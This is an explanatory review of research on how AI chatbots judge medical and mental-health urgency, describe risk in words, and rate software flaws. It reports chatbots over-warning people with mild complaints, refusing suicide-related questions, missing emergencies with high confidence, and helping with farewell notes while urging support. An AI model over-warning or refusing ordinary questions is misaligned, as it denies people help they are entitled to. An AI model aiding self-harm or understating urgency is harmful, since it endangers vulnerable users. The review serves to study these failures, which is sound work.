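The AI judges in Fraile Navarro's study had instructions to rate the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they would score this answer as a C. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025), a small British test, instead counted the most urgent option in each answer. By that count, both chatbots caught all five emergencies, although Gemini also offered a less urgent option for a suspected ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb. Under the rule in Fraile Navarro's study, that answer might have counted as a miss.

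Judges who follow the same rule can still disagree about which recommendation is the main one. The six models each gave one free-text answer to the original wording of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case. One judge placed one answer at D, and the other placed five there.

This problem affects most free-text answers. By a keyword count, 60% of the answers to the patients' messages advised more urgent care only if something the model hadn't been told was true, and 37% asked the patient a question. In a real conversation the patient would reply and the advice could change, but a test with only one message scores the chatbot's first reply as its final decision.

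A conditional answer can be better than any single urgency level, but only if its condition would send the right people to hospital in time. The answers about ketoacidosis mostly did this well. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. A patient with ketoacidosis who followed this advice would go to the emergency department either way, so scoring it as a miss is harsh. Blue lips are a much worse condition for sending someone with an asthma attack to hospital, because they appear late. Advice that leads a patient to wait for them is dangerous, even though it contains the word "now".

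Conditional advice also leaves the user to decide which instruction applies. Brown worries that people offered several options will pick the least urgent. Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues often missed the relevant medical condition in a chatbot's answer, so some users would probably also miss an emergency instruction in the second half of a sentence.

In the replication, the models wrote a new answer for each format, so a difference between formats could come from the scoring or from a real change in the advice. A researcher could distinguish these causes by asking a model to write its answer first and then choose the letter that best matches it.

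### Disagreement about the correct level

A scoring rule can't help if the answer key is wrong. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician with emergency and telehealth experience to label a small sample of answers, many of them difficult. On the 15 most contested answers, the physician's view of the right level was within the accepted range only six times. The physician also did not think the asthma patient clearly belonged at D. Ramaswamy and colleagues, by contrast, write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed.

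One physician's view of a deliberately difficult sample is not enough to overturn labels that three physicians gave independently. But the symptoms-only version of each case does have a weakness, because it removes the test results and keeps the original label. Without the carbon dioxide and oxygen readings, the asthma patient is someone still wheezing after four uses of an inhaler, and the argument for D is weaker.

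The same objection applies to the mild cases, where it favours the chatbot. The sore throat patient can stay at home partly because a strep test was negative. Without that result, some extra caution is reasonable, but advising a visit within two days for nearly every mild sore throat would still be over-warning under the guidelines the physicians used.

### Urgency inside the model

The answer format might matter so much because the model understands the case differently when it expects a multiple-choice question, or because it understands the case equally well but loses something when it turns that understanding into an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside three small models whose internal activity researchers can inspect: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

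They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the physicians had accepted emergency care for a case. Using activity from the description of the case, it ranked an emergency above a non-emergency 95% to 100% of the time. Using activity from just before the model answered, this fell to 80% to 88% for the Gemma models and to about 50%, no better than chance, for Qwen.

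The classifier worked equally well in both formats while the model was reading the case. This was expected, because the models read from left to right and the multiple-choice instructions came after the case, too late to affect how the models processed it. The more useful findings are that the information was there at all and that it was harder for the classifier to detect by the time the model answered.

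That supports the second explanation, with two large reservations. Qwen still chose an acceptable letter about three-quarters of the time in multiple choice, so it must have used information that the classifier could not find at the point just before the answer. And when the researchers altered the internal features most closely linked to the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most two of its 60 answers changed, so they had found a trace of urgency but had not shown that the model relied on it.

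The format also affected the three models differently. The smaller Gemma model was 17 percentage points more accurate in free text, while the larger one was 10 points less accurate. Most of the ratings that differed between formats did so by one level. The larger Gemma model refused to commit to a level in only four of 60 free-text answers, and the others refused less often, so refusals explained little of the gap.

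Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions would improve a model's answers when it already has the information it needs. They told the larger commercial models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, up from 86.7% when it only had to choose a letter, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. The team ran each model only once with these instructions, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but the same instructions clearly do not suit every model.

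### The findings that survive

OpenAI objected that the ChatGPT Health study did not reflect how people use the product, according to OPB. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the critique, but a referee had already raised much the same objection. In the *Peer Review File*, they defend requiring a letter as the answer because it makes results reproducible, and accept that open-ended answers might contain more conditions. They also argue that clear, complete case descriptions make the test easier than real use. The replication only partly supports this, because the models did worse with patients' messages than with the original prompt when answering in free text, but better when they had to choose a letter.

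The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, because it comes from two conditions and other models' rates on the same cases ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later benchmark of respiratory questions, found that three newer models under-warned in 8% to 22% of high-risk cases.

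But the format doesn't explain ChatGPT Health's worst error. The six models in the replication chose the emergency department in all 12 runs of the original prompt for the asthma case with test results. ChatGPT Health chose C for that prompt and for most of its variants. The question and the required letter format were the same, so the difference must lie in the product or the model behind it, which Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded as a version of GPT-5 mini.

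The finding that models over-warn in mild cases also holds up fairly well. It rests on only four scenarios, and some of the symptoms-only labels are debatable, but Reis and colleagues found the same tendency in free-text answers to real patients' questions. The critique did not test the crisis banner, so the banner result is still evidence that the safeguard was erratic in January 2026.

The asthma case is the most useful of these results for developers. ChatGPT Health identified the danger sign in its explanation, so it could have scored full marks on a test of medical knowledge. It then misjudged how soon the patient needed care.

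## Tests of mental health urgency

A chatbot has to judge how urgent a psychiatric emergency is from what someone reports about their thoughts, sleep, eating and behaviour, because a blood test or oxygen reading can rarely settle the question. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how well 15 chatbots do this. The chatbots caught most emergencies and did worst in the middle of the scale, which is almost the reverse of the ChatGPT Health pattern.

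### 15 chatbots and 112 cases

Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a mental health problem and a type of risk, such as depression in a parent whose children depend on them. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote four case descriptions, one per urgency level, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message from the patient, a friend or a relative, with instructions to keep every fact that affected the urgency. Half of the messages were longer than 560 words. The chatbots received definitions of the four levels and had to choose one for each message without asking questions.

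Six of the 1,680 trials never produced an answer. The published counts for the rest give this breakdown:

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (self-care or routine appointment) | 420 | 46.2% | 53.8% | Not possible |
| B (assessment within a week) | 419 | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| C (assessment within 24 to 48 hours) | 420 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
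| D (immediate assessment) | 415 | 94.5% | Not possible | 5.5% |

The chatbots made 786 mistakes. Of these, 763 (97%) were over-warnings, mostly by one level, and the other 23 were emergencies that the chatbots rated C. None of the 839 answers to cases at B or C was too low. The 5.5% miss rate for emergencies is based on 415 answers, but every chatbot saw the same 28 cases, which widens the 95% confidence interval to between 1.8% and 15.9%.

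The chatbots made these errors consistently. When the researchers sent the same messages to 13 of the chatbots twice more, the chatbots chose the same level all three times in 91% of cases, and taking a majority vote barely improved accuracy.

The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the pattern either, although it strongly affected results for the asthma case in Fraile Navarro's study. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran a second version in which the chatbots weren't shown the levels and wrote one sentence of advice, which an AI judge placed on the scale. Accuracy rose from 53% to 59%. The chatbots still caught 96% of emergencies, did worst at level B and over-warned far more often than they under-warned.

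Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate than GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.

### Emergencies without a suicide plan

The 23 misses came from only nine cases. Seven chatbots understated the urgency for a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days, had hardly slept and could not stay safe without supervision. Five did the same for a person with advanced dementia and sudden delirium who was wandering and refusing food, fluids and essential medication.

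In most of these answers, the chatbot described the collapse accurately but chose C, often because the person had no active suicidal intent and was not violent. The chatbots seem to have tied the top level too closely to a few familiar signs of danger. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake with the asthma patient. In one psychiatric case, two chatbots recommended immediate hospital care in their explanation but still chose C, so the error was more in the label than in the advice.

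The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

The miss rate may be higher than about 5% in real use, because the test messages spelled out everything a doctor would need to know. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 90 questions about depression in older people. On the 30 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT under-warned in 17% of answers, Gemini in 27% and Doubao in 37%. Xiao and colleagues say the chatbots also handle indirect signs of risk poorly. An older person may hint at suicidal thoughts by putting their affairs in order or describing themselves as a burden.

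### The same order with different thresholds

Accuracy varied widely between chatbots, from 42% for GPT-4o to 72% for Grok-4. Four of them show how different the errors were:

| Chatbot | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 68% | 48% | 75% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 46% | 36% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 7% | 25% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 14% | 93% | 79% |

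GPT-5.4 caught every emergency, but it also sent 21 of the 28 people at level C for immediate care. Llama 4 Maverick placed 26 of those 28 correctly but missed six emergencies. The two chatbots may differ in their understanding of psychiatry, or they may rank the cases in much the same way, with GPT-5.4 assigning level D at a lower degree of urgency. Weilnhammer and colleagues used three analyses to distinguish between these explanations.

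They began with ordering. For any two cases that belong at different levels, we can check whether the chatbot placed the more serious one higher. Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation, summarises the results for all pairs:

τ_b = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / √(pairs with different correct levels × pairs the chatbot placed at different levels)

τ_b equals 1 if the order is perfect and about 0 if the chatbot's levels are unrelated to the correct ones. A chatbot that always answered one level too high, and answered D for cases already at D, would be right only about the emergencies, so its accuracy would be 25%. But its τ_b would be 0.91, because it would never put a case above a more serious one and would lose only the difference between C and D.

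The real chatbots all had a τ_b between 0.79 and 0.87, even though their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. Chatbots that ordered the cases better were not significantly more accurate. So differences in ordering explain little of the accuracy gap between the best and worst chatbots, though none ordered the cases perfectly.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that contains both ordering and thresholds. In simplified notation, it is

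log-odds of answering level k or higher = βu − tₖ

where u is the correct level of the case as a number. The slope β measures how sharply a chatbot's answers rise as cases become more serious, and the three values of tₖ are its cut-offs.

Giving each chatbot its own cut-offs, instead of one shared set, improved the statistical model's fit by 298 on a measure that would rise by about 42 by chance. This is strong evidence that the chatbots place their cut-offs differently. Giving each chatbot its own slope as well improved the fit by 12, when about 14 would be expected by chance, so there is no evidence that some chatbots separate mild from serious cases more sharply than others.

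Finally, the researchers tested whether changing only the levels would correct the errors. For each chatbot, they looked for the relabelling rule that made its answers most accurate, such as "read B as A and C as B." A rule could merge levels but could not reverse the order of any two cases. The researchers fitted the rules using the chatbots' answers to messages that Claude had written, then applied the same rules to the chatbots' answers to new messages that GPT-5.4 wrote about the same patients.

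Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%. Each of the 13 chatbots that were still available became more accurate, and none caught fewer emergencies than before.

### The limits of the relabelling result

Because the new messages described the same 112 patients, the result doesn't show that the rules would work for new patients. The main concern is that the best rule depends on the mix of patients. This test had equal numbers at every level, but emergencies are probably much rarer among people who write to a general-purpose chatbot. Memorisation is a smaller concern, since there are only 35 possible rules of this kind and a rule can't store the details of individual cases.

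Higher accuracy can also hide new mistakes. GPT-5.4's published results imply that it answered C for at least 17 people who belonged at B and for only seven who belonged at C. The most accurate rule therefore changes all its C answers to B. The rule also changes its B answers to A, and together these changes raise its accuracy on the original messages from 43% to at least 65%. But GPT-5.4 then never uses level C. It still sends 21 of the 28 people at that level for immediate care, and it now tells the other seven, whom it had placed correctly, that they can wait up to a week.

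That happens because the researchers chose the rules to maximise exact matches, which treats every error as equally bad. The number of emergencies caught is also a weak check on this rule. The rule leaves every D answer unchanged, so it can't lose an emergency the chatbot had already caught, but it can still create under-warnings lower down the scale.

The analysis also can't reveal distinctions that a chatbot makes but doesn't express. If it answers D for both a case at C and a case at D, it may have ranked one above the other or not distinguished between them at all. Relabelling can change both answers, but only to the same new label.

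### Where clinicians disagree

How much the chatbots over-warn depends partly on whose levels we treat as correct. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases, with at least five ratings for each. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63% of the time, and they agreed less often about cases meant for B or C than about those meant for A or D. A clinician and a chatbot agreed nearly as often, 58% of the time.

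At least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed on a single level for 62 of the 112 cases. On these cases, replacing the original levels with the clinicians' levels lowers the share of chatbot answers that over-warn from 36% to 23% and raises accuracy by 11 percentage points. This is partly because the clinicians rated some cases as more urgent than the designers had. Of these cases, the designers had placed 11 at level B, and the clinicians moved five of those up to C.

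So more than a third of the apparent over-warning on these cases may come from an answer key that was too relaxed. By this standard, over-warnings still made up 85% of the mistakes, and accuracy was still lowest at B, at 29%, though B had only six cases. The miss rate on emergencies was slightly higher, at 8.1%.

The clinicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Only one of the 50 clinicians was recorded as a psychiatrist, and the specialty of 38 was unknown or too vague to classify. The clinicians spent less than two minutes on a typical case.

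### Questions about suicide at five levels of risk

Ryan McBain of the RAND research institute and colleagues studied the related decision of whether a chatbot should answer a question about suicide directly. Euronews (2025) reported that clinicians scored 30 questions by how likely an answer was to help someone act on suicidal thoughts. These scores measure the danger of the answer, not the urgency of the person's situation, so someone in crisis may still ask a low-risk question, such as one about statistics.

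According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the team asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times. All three did well at the extremes. GPT-4o mini and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and none of the chatbots ever answered a very high-risk question directly. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer at the levels in between did not differ significantly from the odds at very low risk.

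A chatbot that ordered the questions perfectly could still show a flat response rate followed by a sudden drop, if it answered every question below "very high" and no others. But that single threshold would not produce the considerable variation McBain described in responses to middle-level questions. The chatbots were probably reacting to features of the questions that the clinicians weighed differently. With only 30 questions spread over five levels, though, the study could easily have missed moderate differences between neighbouring levels.

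Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gemini's low odds reflect a tendency to refuse rather than a stronger warning.

The review also describes research by Lauderdale and colleagues in which chatbots assessed suicide risk in veterans. The chatbots underrated the risk in the most acute cases and overrated it in the least acute. Their treatment plans followed their ratings of long-term risk but not of immediate risk. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran.

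### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

To warn someone well, a model has to notice the danger, decide how urgent it is and tell the person what to do. Weilnhammer and colleagues mainly tested how models judge urgency. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that notice a crisis also give the right advice.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors working with the company Scale AI wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Each conversation has its own rubric, which a language model drafted and a clinician heavily revised. The criteria cover seven areas, including recognising the distress, calming the situation and pointing to suitable help. Three AI judges checked the final reply from each of 25 models against the rubric. Their verdicts matched those of individual clinicians at least as closely as the clinicians'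 verdicts matched each other.

The median model met 83% of the weighted criteria for recognising distress, but 70% of those for pointing to help and 46% of those for calming the situation. Rein and colleagues also found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one action that the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. This rate ranged from 16% for the best model to 70% for the worst.

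It would be easy to read the 35.3% as the share of conversations without a referral, but most of these replies did refer the person somewhere. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of them:

| Content of the conversation | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help at any point | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
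| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route to human help at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is representative, models offered no route to help at any point in about 2% of the crises they recognised, and none in the final reply in about 6%. Some of that 6% are debatable failures, because in 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the model had already suggested help in an earlier message that the user could still scroll up to.

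The larger problem is advice that is too general for the situation. A model that suggests "talking to someone you trust" to a person who has described a plan has recognised the distress and made a referral, but with too little urgency. A test that only checks whether the model recognises distress would miss this error.

Rein and colleagues cite an evaluation by Bentley and colleagues that found a similar gap in ten general-purpose models. The models were best at detecting suicide risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care.

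Rein and colleagues also found that scores hardly changed with the stage of the crisis. Models averaged 70.5% when the user was thinking about harm, 70.0% when planning it and 71.9% when acting on it. The researchers treat this as a failure to improve as the danger grows, but similar scores don't show that the models gave everyone the same warning. Each conversation is scored against criteria for what that conversation requires, so a model that matched its advice to the danger could meet the same share of criteria at every stage.

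A referral is also inadequate if the rest of the reply undermines it. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide outright. But they often urged the user to seek support while helping, in the same reply, with a farewell note or other material that should have raised concern.

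### Silence from a separate filter

In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a content filter blocked the answer. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model.

The filter blocked 34% of replies in conversations with an escalating pattern of distress, but fewer than 1% in those classed as suicidal ideation or as suicide planning and preparation. Rein and colleagues conclude that it reacted more to agitation than to mortal danger. But they also found that, across all types of conversation, the filter blocked 17.8% of replies when the user was planning harm and 2.4% when the user was only thinking about it. As with ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, the evidence better supports calling the filter erratic than backwards.

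Empty replies can also distort comparisons between models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 overall, but only because it gave fewer empty replies. Fable 5 did better in the conversations that both models answered.

### What models think of their own omissions

A model might leave out a referral because it doesn't know one is needed, or because it judges the reply better without it. Rein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by showing each model one of its own failed replies next to a clinician-edited reply that met the criterion the first had missed. They asked the model which was the better message to send, without identifying either reply. In a separate test, they revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it.

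Failures at the second task, telling the replies apart, accounted for only 4% of the rubric weight that the models had lost. For 85% of it, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not consistently prefer to send it. When the missing item was a route to help, the models explicitly defended leaving it out in 39% of their explanations.

The 85% probably overstates the disagreement about referrals, because the models may have disliked other things about the clinicians' replies. When the researchers replaced those with another model's replies that met the criterion, models preferred them to their own in 34% of comparisons, up from 10%. Models also tended to favour longer replies. Even so, most of the shortfall came from models applying a different standard from the clinicians, and very little from failing to see what was missing. Rein and colleagues leave open which standard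 is right.

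## Experiments on how models put risk into words

In the triage tests, a chatbot had to judge how dangerous a situation was and then describe the danger, so a wrong answer could come from either step. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested only the second step by giving nine models the risk and asking for phrases to describe it.

### Seven phrases for a known probability

The researchers simulated the output of a forecasting system. Each forecast was a list of 100 plausible values for the probability of an event, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The values centred on one of ten probabilities between 5% and 95%, and clustered tightly in some forecasts and loosely in others. The model chose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the certainty of the forecast, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The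 same range of forecasts appeared in six settings: a catastrophic flood, a patient's cancer, an anaphylactic reaction to a painkiller, a bet, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights.

The team asked the model each question ten times. Their consistency score is the share of answer pairs that match. If a model answers "likely" nine times and "very likely" once, 36 of the 45 pairs match, so the score is 0.8.

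The calibration score compares forecasts that received different phrases and counts how often the stronger phrase went with the higher probability. It then subtracts marks for a narrow vocabulary:

calibration score = share of pairs in the right order × log(phrases used) / log(7)

A model that picks at random from all seven phrases scores about 0.5, and one that always uses the same phrase scores 0. Despite its name, the score measures ordering and range of vocabulary, so a model could get a perfect score while calling a 45% chance "likely" and a 65% chance "virtually certain".

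| Model | Likelihood, calibration | Likelihood, consistency | Uncertainty, calibration | Uncertainty, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
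| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that language models are generally consistent but miscalibrated. For likelihood, this conclusion mainly describes the small models, which made up most of the sample. GPT-5.4 ordered the probabilities almost perfectly. Its phrases differed from published expert definitions, including those of the UN's climate panel, by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 for the other models. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point.

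Every model described uncertainty badly, mostly because it kept to a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The initial scoring made the results look worse than they were. It compared the phrases with a simulation setting that controls how tightly the values cluster. When the researchers instead compared them with the variance of the simulated distribution, which also depends on the central probability, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. A model that used only three phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.56, so GPT-5.4 may have ranked the forecasts quite well with too few phrases.

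The models might also have struggled to summarise 100 numbers. To check, the team stated the central probability and the strength of the evidence in the prompt. No model's calibration improved, and several small models did slightly worse, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words. The exact figures did make the scores more alike across the six settings, so the subject may affect a model less when the prompt gives a clear number.

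### The same probability at different stakes

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues classed the flood, cancer and anaphylaxis settings as high-stakes, the bet as medium, and the restaurants and northern lights as low. The setting affected most models' calibration scores, but high stakes did not consistently raise or lower them.

The score doesn't settle whether high stakes made the wording stronger, because the researchers calculated it separately for each setting and it depends on the order of the phrases. If a model called a 35% chance "unlikely" for a restaurant table and "about as likely as not" for cancer, and strengthened its other phrases in the same way, the order would still be right in both settings and the score would barely change. GPT-5.4 provides clearer evidence, because it used one phrase for each probability and kept the boundaries between phrases stable. It apparently described a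 15% chance of a flood and a 15% chance of northern lights in the same words.

Some people might see that as a fault, since a flood matters more. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that a model may be right to avoid extreme phrases in medical settings, though their score would penalise it for doing so.

I think GPT-5.4's behaviour is right for a phrase that describes probability, because severity should change the advice instead. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of causing a serious reaction, and a patient would refuse it if the chance were above 25%. If the model inflates its wording until the patient hears 30%, the patient refuses a drug they would otherwise have accepted. They already allowed for severity when they set their limit, so the inflated wording counts it twice. Avoiding "exceptionally unlikely" in a conversation about cancer can also mislead the patient, even if it seems kind.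 If chances of 5% and 25% are both described as "unlikely", the patient can't tell them apart.

The argument is weaker if readers already take severity into account when they interpret a phrase. The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* kept mild and severe outcomes separate because people might read the same word differently for each. If they do, a fixed phrase might not convey a fixed probability. Giving the probability as a number alongside the phrase largely avoids this problem.

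### Missing numbers for worried patients

Chatbots often leave the number out, and more often when the condition is serious. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what words such as "rare" and "common" meant for a medical risk. They varied the severity of the condition and whether the patient sounded anxious. Each chatbot answered 800 questions. If half of these involved a severe condition and half used anxious wording, the published rates imply the following shares of answers without a number:

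| Chatbot | Mild condition | Severe condition | Calm wording | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 88.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 90.8% | 95.2% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 65.7% | 86.5% | 61.2% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 38.5% | 19.0% | 42.8% |

Across the four, the odds that an answer gave no number were 3.25 times as high for severe conditions and 4.63 times as high for anxious wording. Anxious patients also got answers 69% longer and slightly easier to read. The extra text may have been comforting, but earlier research suggests that patients want numbers. Anxiety is a poor reason to withhold a number, because a patient's tone doesn't change how likely or severe the harm is.

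In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues required the chatbots to give a number for each word. For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the number changed significantly with the condition's severity or with anxious wording. Even for mild conditions and calm patients, the numbers matched everyday usage better than official usage. In European Commission guidance on side effects, "rare" means between 0.01% and 0.1%. The chatbots put it at 4.2% on average, so a patient who asks one to explain a leaflet could get a figure more than 40 times too high.

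Jackson and colleagues ran these tests in March 2025, and later models show some of the same patterns. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions as people do but gave higher numbers, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

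A model that takes a word to mean a higher probability than readers do may understate risks when it writes. If it takes "unlikely" to mean 25% and uses the word for a 25% risk, a reader who takes it to mean 18% will underestimate the danger. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found instead that models overstated risks when they chose the phrases, but they compared the choices with experts' definitions, while Petridis and colleagues used surveys of how people understand the words.

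Newer models still react to a patient's fears, in different ways. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared models' answers to questions from patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, who feared either a rupture or the treatment. GPT-5.4 gave short answers to both groups and hedged slightly less when the patient feared a rupture. Claude Opus 4.6 included a disclaimer in more than 93% of its answers to each group. Gemini 3 Pro opened with its recommendation 30% of the time for patients who feared treatment, but only 4.5% of the time for those who feared a rupture, when it usually began with empathy instead. Beginning that way would be risky in an emergency.

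### Matching hedges to internal certainty

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trained models to match their hedging to how much their own answers varied. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured the model's confidence in an answer as the share of samples that did not contradict it. They then rewrote the answers with matching hedges and trained the model on them. For example, if eight of ten samples agreed that Woody Allen directed a film, the training answer would say this was "quite likely".

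They scored an answer's faithfulness by the gap between its confidence and how certain it sounded:

faithfulness = 1 − average |certainty expressed − confidence|

The overall score averages this across levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. The three models tested had 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores to at most 0.59, while the better version of the training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model improved by a similar amount on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

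So training can make hedges informative, at least for short factual answers. But Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way will express confidence in answers it consistently gets wrong. Their scale also treats disagreement among samples as evidence against an answer. After training, the largest model attached "impossible" to 34% of its own answers, though in most of those cases it probably just lacked the knowledge to answer.

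That habit would be dangerous in a warning. Suppose someone describes sudden, tearing chest pain, and a fifth of the model's sampled answers attribute it to a tear in the main artery. On Eikema's scale, the faithful hedge would be "almost impossible". Even a perfectly calibrated "there is a 20% chance of a tear" leaves out the most important advice, which is to go to an emergency department now. To give that advice, the model also has to weigh the severity of a tear against the burden of an unnecessary trip.

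### Confidence and the cost of being wrong

Models often fail to make that second step even when the costs are in the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models difficult questions that they could answer or skip. A correct answer earned one point, a skipped question earned none, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. A model with confidence c should answer only if

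c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

This is the same rule as the earlier one for a single warning, except that the model decides whether to skip a question instead of whether to warn. At a penalty of 10, the model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and at a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% confident.

The models almost never skipped a question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer, and telling them to decide whether to answer using a rule based on their confidence made hardly any difference. The penalty didn't change their stated confidence either, which is correct, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. GPT-5 nano's average confidence was only 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions followed the rule just 19% of the time. When the researchers instead made the decisions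 by applying the rule to its stated confidence, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models often have a sound estimate of their uncertainty but don't act on it. The first half of that claim is doubtful for these questions, where the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was at least 47 percentage points for every model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) complicates it further, finding that a model's stated confidence better predicted whether it would later stand by an answer than whether the answer was right. The chatbots that reported high confidence while missing psychiatric emergencies fit this pattern.

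However, the finding that the models did not respond to the penalty holds regardless of how accurate their confidence was. A developer who trains a model to state accurate probabilities, for example with reinforcement learning, would still need either to train it to act on the stakes or to apply the threshold in separate software.

### Severity ratings for software flaws

Outside medicine, the best evidence on severity comes from software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 and sorts the scores into None, Low, Medium, High and Critical. It covers severity and ease of attack, but not how likely an attack is in a given organisation.

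In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to rate the severity of real software flaws, using 240 reports by the researchers who found them. The researchers and the software's makers had already agreed on a rating for each report. The best prompting result was 49.6% of reports rated correctly, only ten percentage points better than always answering "Medium". All 30 combinations of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the reports too high, and one rated 91% of them too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports.

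Chatbots also over-warn people with minor complaints, perhaps partly for the same reason. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high rating, but a low rating requires evidence that no such route exists, which reports rarely contain. Feng and colleagues found that the models often noticed missing information and then assumed the worst. Likewise, ChatGPT Health advised the patient with the sore throat to see a doctor until the prompt included a negative strep test.

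A CVSS score should reflect the severity that the evidence supports, even though assuming the worst can be sensible when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. A company using the score can then decide separately how cautious to be. If the score already includes caution, the company can't tell which flaws to fix first.

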